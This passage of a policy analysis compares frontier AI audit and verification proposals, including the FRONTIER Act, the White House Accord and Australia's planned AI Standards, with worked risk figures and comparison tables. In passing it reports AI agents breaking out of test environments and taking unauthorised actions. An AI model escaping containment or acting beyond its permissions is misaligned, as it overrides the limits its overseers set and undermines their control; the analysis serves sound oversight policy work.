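The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days. It would also license the verifiers. Each applicant would propose its own tests and methods, and an official at the department would have to find them adequate before granting a licence.

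The bill does give verifiers a definition of acceptable safeguards, which is that the model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Few other legal texts come this close to a risk acceptance criterion, but the definition is weak. In the earlier worked example, the model without safeguards would save 300 lives a year and cause 200 expected deaths, so it would satisfy the definition.

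The verdict could also depend on which verifier the developer hired. The figure of 200 deaths assumes that the model adds 0.1 percentage points to each attack's chance of success. A verifier that estimated 0.2 points would expect 400 deaths and fail the model. Experts could easily disagree by much more than that.

Suppose there are five licensed verifiers, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them would approve it is:

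1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

A developer that could find out in advance which verifier was likely to approve would have a much better than 20% chance of passing. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding, but the developer still chooses its verifier. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would remove this advantage.

The consequences of failing are also limited. A verifier would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or intended to do. The verifier would then say whether that was enough. A developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to report, but the bill sets no direct penalty for declining a recommended correction. The Commerce Department could make some corrections compulsory through rules, but it could suspend a model only if the model posed an *imminent*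 catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies act before a risk became imminent.

Passing an audit wouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits, but the verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without this immunity, a small audit firm might well refuse the work, because one mistake could cost it billions of dollars. But the immunity would also make losing a licence the main punishment for a careless audit.

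Anthropic's draft bill would also rely on outside evaluators. A favorable review would presumably help a developer resist a court order blocking its model. Amodei has since proposed legal safety thresholds, under which evaluators would no longer set the most important criteria.

Congress hasn't passed any of these proposals. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

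### Whether federal law should override the states

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. Illinois could no longer require its audits if a court treated that requirement as "new", a term the bill doesn't define. SB 813 might survive because it doesn't require developers to do anything.

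Trahan's office argued for the earlier draft as a single standard with several enforcers, since state attorneys general could also sue. With one set of criteria, developers would not have to prepare for different audits in different states, and the results would be easier to compare. But if the federal criteria were weak, no state could show that stricter ones were workable.

The override would take effect immediately, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. California's and New York's duties might therefore lapse months before the federal ones began.

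Adequacy checks would take even longer. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the department would have until late August to write its rules. If it licensed the first verifier at the end of that year, very large developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029. By then INCITS could have finished its standard, even at ISO's slowest pace.

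Opposition to the override has been strong. Unions and consumer groups rejected the June draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from another bill.

Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version would override only less stringent state laws. This would change the federal rules from a maximum to a minimum, and states could experiment with stricter ones. Courts would still need a way to compare stringency. If a state law required monthly audits of compliance and the federal law required six-monthly audits of adequacy, it wouldn't be obvious which was stricter without a common measure of protection.

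### The White House Accord

The quickest deadlines come from a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which have safety frameworks of their own, are not among the signatories. Each company promised four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

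1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* also notes that it doesn't set technical standards for what auditors must test. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. For now, an auditor can examine whether a company's controls do what the company intended, but the accord gives no basis for saying that the company should have intended them to do more.

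On 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed on dates, as CNA (2026) reported:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for implementing controls that monitor models' alignment |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

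The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor might use that month to help improve the standards, but it would then have to judge rules it had helped write. Accountants generally avoid this because people are poor critics of their own work.

The companies' standards could converge on some subjects. Several signatories have recently had agents break out of test environments, so they have similar problems and good reason to compare solutions. If two companies hired the same auditor, the auditor would also see which had the better controls. The accord specifically calls for companies to stop models from gaining unintended access to other systems, and rules for network restrictions and emergency shutdowns may well become more alike.

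The companies are less likely to agree on acceptable risk, because their thresholds differ and a shared one could block a company's next model. If all six must agree, the least willing company can hold out for weaker terms.

Promises to a president may not last beyond his term. In 2024, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep their 2023 promises to the Biden administration, and only some said explicitly that they would (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). The accord's signatories recognised that it might eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law.

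### Australia's plan and the Paris declaration

Australia proposes to start with a regulator. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that it would legislate "AI Standards" for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. According to Piper Alderman, companies would have to maintain security throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and respond when the standards change.

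A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Nuclear safety divides the work similarly. Unlike an auditor hired by the companies, the regulator would not depend on their budgets.

The government hasn't published a bill, and the plan leaves most of the difficult terms undefined. It doesn't say, for example, which companies count as frontier developers, what makes a risk "serious", or how much access evaluators would get. It also doesn't say whether the government could use a company's own reports against it in court. A parliamentary committee had recommended some protection for companies that report voluntarily, because companies that fear punishment may stay silent.

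On the day of the announcement, the government also released 18 recommendations from a review of the OpenAI incident at the Medicare portal. One was to consider compulsory reporting deadlines, so incident reporting may be the first part of the plan to get precise rules.

Australia is a small market with limited power to set a standard alone, since a developer could withhold its models if it disliked the terms. The Paris declaration could help, because the six governments and ten companies that signed it have committed to common technical standards. But most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, which haven't signed, so the signatories can't impose a standard on them except as a condition of selling abroad.

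Google and Meta did not join the Paris declaration but signed the White House Accord, so companies are now promising to develop shared standards in two groups with different members. Unless someone coordinates them, the groups could define the same risks differently.

The measures so far compare as follows.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who writes the criteria | What a pass is worth |
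|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Mainly the developer | A published result, apparently without legal protection |
| California SB 813 | Law, with designation rules due by 2028 | The verifier, subject to state criteria for choosing verifiers | Evidence in a lawsuit, but not conclusive |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Bill | The developer, above a federal minimum | A published result |
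| FRONTIER Act, verification | Bill | The verifier, with federal approval | A favourable report to the government, but no immunity for the developer |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal | Undecided, though Amodei wants thresholds in law | Probably some help in resisting a court order |
| White House Accord | Voluntary agreement | Each company, until they agree on something shared | Reputation only |
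| Australia's AI Standards | Government plan | Parliament and probably the regulator | Undecided |

### Whether audits will lead to a standard

Fathom argues that writing perfect rules and leaving them unchanged won't work because AI changes too fast. It prefers a competitive market in which licensed verifiers improve their methods, and the government revokes a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. Auditors would see what several companies do, learn which checks find problems, and gradually adopt the same ones. A committee could then write those checks down.

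The laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories also tested electrical equipment for nine years before publishing its first safety standard in 1903. An engineer had founded it in 1894 with backing from American insurers, and many of its later standards became national ones. But fires were common, so insurers could see from their claims when the laboratory had approved something dangerous.

Frontier verifiers will get this kind of feedback much less often. Suppose each developer has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. A verifier with four clients would wait about 50 years, on average, before one of them caused a catastrophe. Until then, a careless verifier and a careful one would have equally good records, and developers might choose between them on price.

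Lesser incidents, such as unauthorised actions by AI agents, are far more frequent. If an agent escaped from a test environment shortly after a verifier had approved it, other verifiers would want to know what that verifier had missed. Audits could therefore produce shared criteria fairly quickly for containing agents, keeping logs and reporting incidents. They are unlikely to do the same for biological weapons, because nobody can wait for failures to find out which threshold was too high.

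On the other hand, audits may make weak frameworks look stronger than they are. A customer who hears that a developer "passed an independent audit" may not ask what criteria the auditor used. Legislators may also feel less pressure to set a limit on risk once every large developer has an auditor. Brundage and colleagues support auditing but share part of this concern, and list keeping audits from becoming a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges.

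Audits could also make differences between companies harder to undo. Developers already use different baselines to measure how much help their models give. Once a developer has paid for tests, trained staff and built up years of audited results on its own baseline, it will resist a standard that uses another.

The history of accounting suggests that such differences can be undone, though mostly by law. Before 2005, listed European companies reported under various national accounting rules, and decades of auditing under those rules had not produced a single European standard. About 7,000 companies then switched to one international set of rules for their group accounts because EU legislation required it.

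The worry about weak certificates is therefore more justified where audits check only compliance, as in Illinois. Fathom's optimism is more plausible for problems that produce regular incidents. Delaying all audits until the standard is ready would be a mistake, because a standards committee needs evidence of what developers do, and auditors can collect it.

Lawmakers can lower the risk of locking in weak rules. They could require all auditors to answer some of the same questions, such as how much extra help with weapons a framework allows before the developer must act, and what baseline that help is measured against. A company that allowed thirty percentage points would then have to disclose it, and readers could compare it with a company that allowed two. Lawmakers could also require every audit report to state prominently whether the auditor assessed the framework's adequacy or only the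 developer's compliance with it. Finally, they could require auditors to switch to a recognised standard within a year of its publication, so that developers couldn't keep using their own criteria indefinitely.
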